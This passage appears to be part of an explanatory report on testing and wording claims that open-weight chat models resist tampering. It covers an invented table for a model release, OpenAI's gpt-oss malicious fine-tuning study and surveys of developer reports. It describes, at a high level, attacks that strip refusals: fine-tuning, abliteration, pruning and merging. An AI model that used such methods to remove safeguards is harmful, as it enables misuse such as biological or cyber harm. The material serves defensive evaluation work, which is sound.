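Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns whether an ordinary user will remove a safeguard by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns whether any adversary can remove it on purpose. An average suits the first question, but its weights should reflect how often users choose each method. If 90% of customers fine-tune with LoRA, the average in the invented example becomes 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 25% = 56.5%. The tester's list gave LoRA a weight of about 7%, and there's no reason to think customers use it that rarely.

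The worst result can be a fluke, so the tester should repeat the attack that produced it before reporting it. The tester should also publish the individual results so that readers can group them differently. Tamirisa and colleagues published the LoRA results, but Qi and colleagues complain that the paper's security claims didn't emphasize them.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a company is about to release an open-weight chat model with eight billion parameters, and its draft announcement calls the model "resistant to malicious fine-tuning". This example is invented, including all the figures in the table.

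| Field | What the company writes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protected outcome | The average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 requests about weapons and computer crime stays below 0.2 | Scores on requests that were absent from the defensive training; a person's reading of a sample of answers |
| Attacker access | All weights, code and documentation | A list of what the company will publish |
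| Tools in scope | Fine-tuning, with LoRA or on all weights, on harmful or harmless data. Not covered: abliteration, prefilling, pruning, merging with other models | Results for each tool in scope, and a quick trial of each tool left out |
| Budget | 200 steps of 32 examples, so at most 6,400 distinct examples | A cost curve that runs well past 200 steps |
| Capability to keep | 90% of the undefended reference's score on a general exam | Exam scores for the released model and for every attacked copy |
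| Enforcement | Nothing enforces the step limit or the list of tools | None, since the company makes no claim to enforce anything |
| Attacks tried | Ten recipes with five seeds each, or 50 runs, plus one trial of each excluded tool | Settings and code that an outsider can rerun |
| Worst result | 0.18 at 200 steps, 0.46 at 500 steps, 0.71 after abliteration | A table of all runs, with the worst ones repeated |
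| Retest events | A new version of the model; a published attack on this kind of defense; new defaults in a popular trainer | The name of the person responsible for watching for them |

The company can now replace the draft with something like this:

In 50 test attacks, fine-tuning the model for up to 200 steps never raised its average StrongREJECT score above 0.18. After 500 steps the score reached 0.46, and after abliteration it reached 0.71. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it for 500 steps or abliterate it. The safeguard should keep customers from removing refusals by accident during short training runs, but it will not stop a deliberate attacker.

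The new version is less impressive, but a customer can use it. Someone who plans to fine-tune the model for 1,000 steps can see that the claim doesn't cover this and that they should test the refusals again afterwards. A government adviser can see that criminals could misuse the model.

Filling in the table also changed the claim. The draft was about malicious fine-tuning, but the evidence supports only a claim about accidents. The company might have noticed this without the table, but the entries for enforcement and worst result make it easy to see.

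For a hosted fine-tuning service, the entry for enforcement could describe a real control, so the same test results would support a stronger claim. But the provider would have to stop customers from getting around a step limit by fine-tuning the same model repeatedly, since three jobs of 200 steps add up to 600.

The company settled on 200 steps after seeing the defense fail at 500. Choosing a limit to fit the results is acceptable as long as the failure beyond the limit appears next to it. If the company published only the 0.18 figure, readers would assume that 200 steps was a considered guess about attackers. It's better to write the first five fields before testing and then report any that changed.

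### What OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues published a claim about gpt-oss that fills in most of these fields. They describe an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the ability to collect harmful data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. They assume this attacker can't train a model of the same quality from scratch.

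That budget is far larger than the $50 another attacker might spend on removing refusals. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals themselves, with a round of training that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, rather than trying to show that the refusals would survive. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a difficult science exam. The rest of the study measured what an attacker could do with the resulting model, so its conclusions don't depend on users leaving the safeguards in place.

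For biology, the researchers then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it expert data. Some of this data came from a set of laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors for gpt-oss to find. The results show that a refusal test reveals little about a model's abilities. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%, though it was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

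The main comparison was with OpenAI's hosted o3 model, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The trained version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight rival that also had a browser.

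Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. The researchers used 264 hacking puzzles, and the model's score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. No model solved any of the simulated networks without hints. Other methods, such as sampling several possible next actions and letting the model choose, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They note that an attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

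They are also fairly open about the weak points of the test:

- They tested a near-final version of the model, not the exact file they released.
- Their training data were limited. The hacking set, for instance, had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.
- They gave the model simple tools, and more elaborate setups might have raised its scores.
- They did no additional pretraining, which could have restored some of the biology that OpenAI had filtered out.
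- They didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models.

The last of these probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, so it errs on the side of caution. The limits on data, tools and pretraining could each have made gpt-oss look less capable than it is. Those limits matter more to a reader who cares about absolute risk, because the attacker in the threat model could spend months on better data and tools.

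The study's conclusion also depends on which other models existed at the time. In the study, dated August 5, 2025, Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could already do in biology, without substantially advancing the frontier. SecureBio's tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because both came out after its analysis was finished, so the comparison was already incomplete when OpenAI published it. Stronger open-weight models have appeared since, which makes it easier for gpt-oss to pass the comparison, but better fine-tuning methods could still raise what gpt-oss can do.

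Comparisons with existing models can also mislead, as the researchers themselves point out. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model two points more capable than the best one available. Each can truthfully describe the added risk as small, but together they have raised the frontier by 20 points. A claim about added risk therefore also needs a fixed limit, which here was OpenAI's "High" threshold.

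### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of ten widely used language models. They considered organizations that had released a model in 2025 and took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. From each, they chose the 2025 model with the most downloads as of October 2025. The ten organizations included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM.

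| Subject | Reports that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 |
| Tests of the model after tampering | 1 |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | 0 |

Only OpenAI's gpt-oss report included tampering tests. Casper and colleagues found no mention of such tests for any of the image and video generators they reviewed, although they chose those models because people often use them to make deepfakes.

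In the review, "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing, because it may have run tests and kept the results private. The review recorded only whether a report mentioned a subject and at what length, so a thorough test and a poor one would count the same. But an unpublished test is about as useful as no test to someone who has to rely on the model.

The review is more than a year old, and companies have released many open-weight models since. Amazon (2026) introduced one of the strongest American ones, Ergo, on December 1. Amazon advertises that customers can run Ergo on their own hardware or "customize it with their own data". Field 2 is therefore easy to fill in, since customers control the weights, the training recipe and the inference configuration. A customer who wants to rely on Ergo's refusals after fine-tuning should look for test results from fine-tuned copies, not the coding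 benchmarks in the announcement.

Much of the evidence about tampering in 2026 came from outsiders who tested models after release. Claims about broken safeguards need the same fields as claims about working ones. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reported that researchers had tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and found that all of their safeguards could be defeated. This is a fair public summary of *TamperBench*, by Hossain and colleagues. But it leaves out that the 21 included versions with added defenses, which are not popular models, and that an attack counted only if the model kept most of its capability. Readers need those details to compare the result with a developer's claim.

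### What published guidance asks for

The older guidance is mostly about testing. Zloczower and colleagues attribute the doubling check behind cost curves to recommendations that Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019. The check covers field 4, and the capability measurements that Zloczower and colleagues add to it cover field 5.

On the attacker's access, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, points out that auditors who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs can't assess what happens when someone modifies it. Auditors with full access can make more rigorous estimates of the worst case. For open weights, full access just gives the auditor what every attacker will have. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls for tests of prompts, internal activity and weights, which covers field 3.

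Qi and colleagues are the most explicit that developers should state their assumptions as well as test them. They ask developers to say whether a safeguard resists harmless modifications, a limited set of modifications or adversaries in general. Within that threat model, they want developers to use attacks built for the particular defense, several random seeds and more than one measure of safety, and to check how much the defense reduces usefulness. They also advise working out how a defense operates, because that shows where to attack it, as it did with TAR.

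Qi and colleagues' list has no equivalent of field 6, possibly because they wrote about open weights, where the developer can enforce almost nothing. But a reader of a claim about a hosted model needs to know which limits the provider's server applies.

Policymakers are also interested in safeguards that survive modification. Qi and colleagues cite as an example a 2024 draft on managing misuse risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and they observe that most stakeholders care more about deliberate attackers than about accidents. If they are right, anyone whose claim covers only accidents needs to state that limit prominently, because many readers will be looking for a claim about deliberate attacks.

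### If no test can cover every attack

Testing everything an attacker might do would take too much computing, according to Casper and colleagues. Researchers also don't yet know which variations of an attack are necessary for a good test and which are redundant. Besides fine-tuning a model, an attacker can prune it, merge it with another or compress it. Casper and colleagues say that researchers have not yet properly studied these attacks against defenses built to resist tampering.

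This is a good argument against claims about every attacker, and it's the reason for stating limits. Limits make the testing manageable, so Underwriters Laboratories can issue a TL-15 rating without imagining every possible burglar.

Part of the objection still stands, because AI has no agreed list of common tools. Two developers can both claim resistance to fine-tuning and mean different things. Hossain and colleagues argue that without standard methods, it is hard to judge how promising defenses are or what precautions a developer should take before a release. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, credit AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image classifiers, with speeding up work on robustness in that field. They hope their software will do the same for open-weight models.

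A standard set of attacks would make claims easier to compare, but a developer could train against it and pass while still being vulnerable to other attacks. The toolkit implements only two kinds of attack, fine-tuning and the removal of refusals, and Dombrowski and colleagues list this as a limitation. As with jailbreak tests, developers should also run attacks designed for the specific defense and label the two results separately in field 8.

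### If strict standards discourage partial defenses

Developers might also stop publishing imperfect defenses if they have to report the worst result for each one. Casper and colleagues note that companies already have little incentive to develop safeguards for open weights, and that researchers who work on them take a large risk for a limited reward. They also think imperfect methods can reduce harm substantially when developers combine them.

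The nine fields don't set a minimum standard, so a developer can still publish a claim that covers only accidents. A rule requiring protection against every attack would exclude nearly every available safeguard.

Testing need not be expensive, at least for models of modest size. If a fine-tuning run costs $50, the 50 runs in the invented example cost $2,500. Simulating an attacker with a seven-figure budget costs far more, but only a developer whose model might help with something as serious as a biological weapon needs to do that.

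Incentives are a more serious problem, because a company that publishes a score of 0.71 after abliteration will look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the competitor's model is easier to abuse. Similarly, Qi and colleagues chose to retest RepNoise and TAR because both papers clearly defined their threat models and described when the defenses would fail. Vaguer claims would have been harder to refute and might have escaped the retest.

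Developers can't fix this on their own, because it depends on whether the people who read safety claims, such as customers, journalists and regulators, treat an empty field as a bad sign. A buyer could start by asking every supplier to fill in all nine fields. "We didn't test that" is an acceptable answer, and it gives the buyer something to compare. If a supplier leaves the worst result blank, the buyer should assume the result is no better than the undefended reference.
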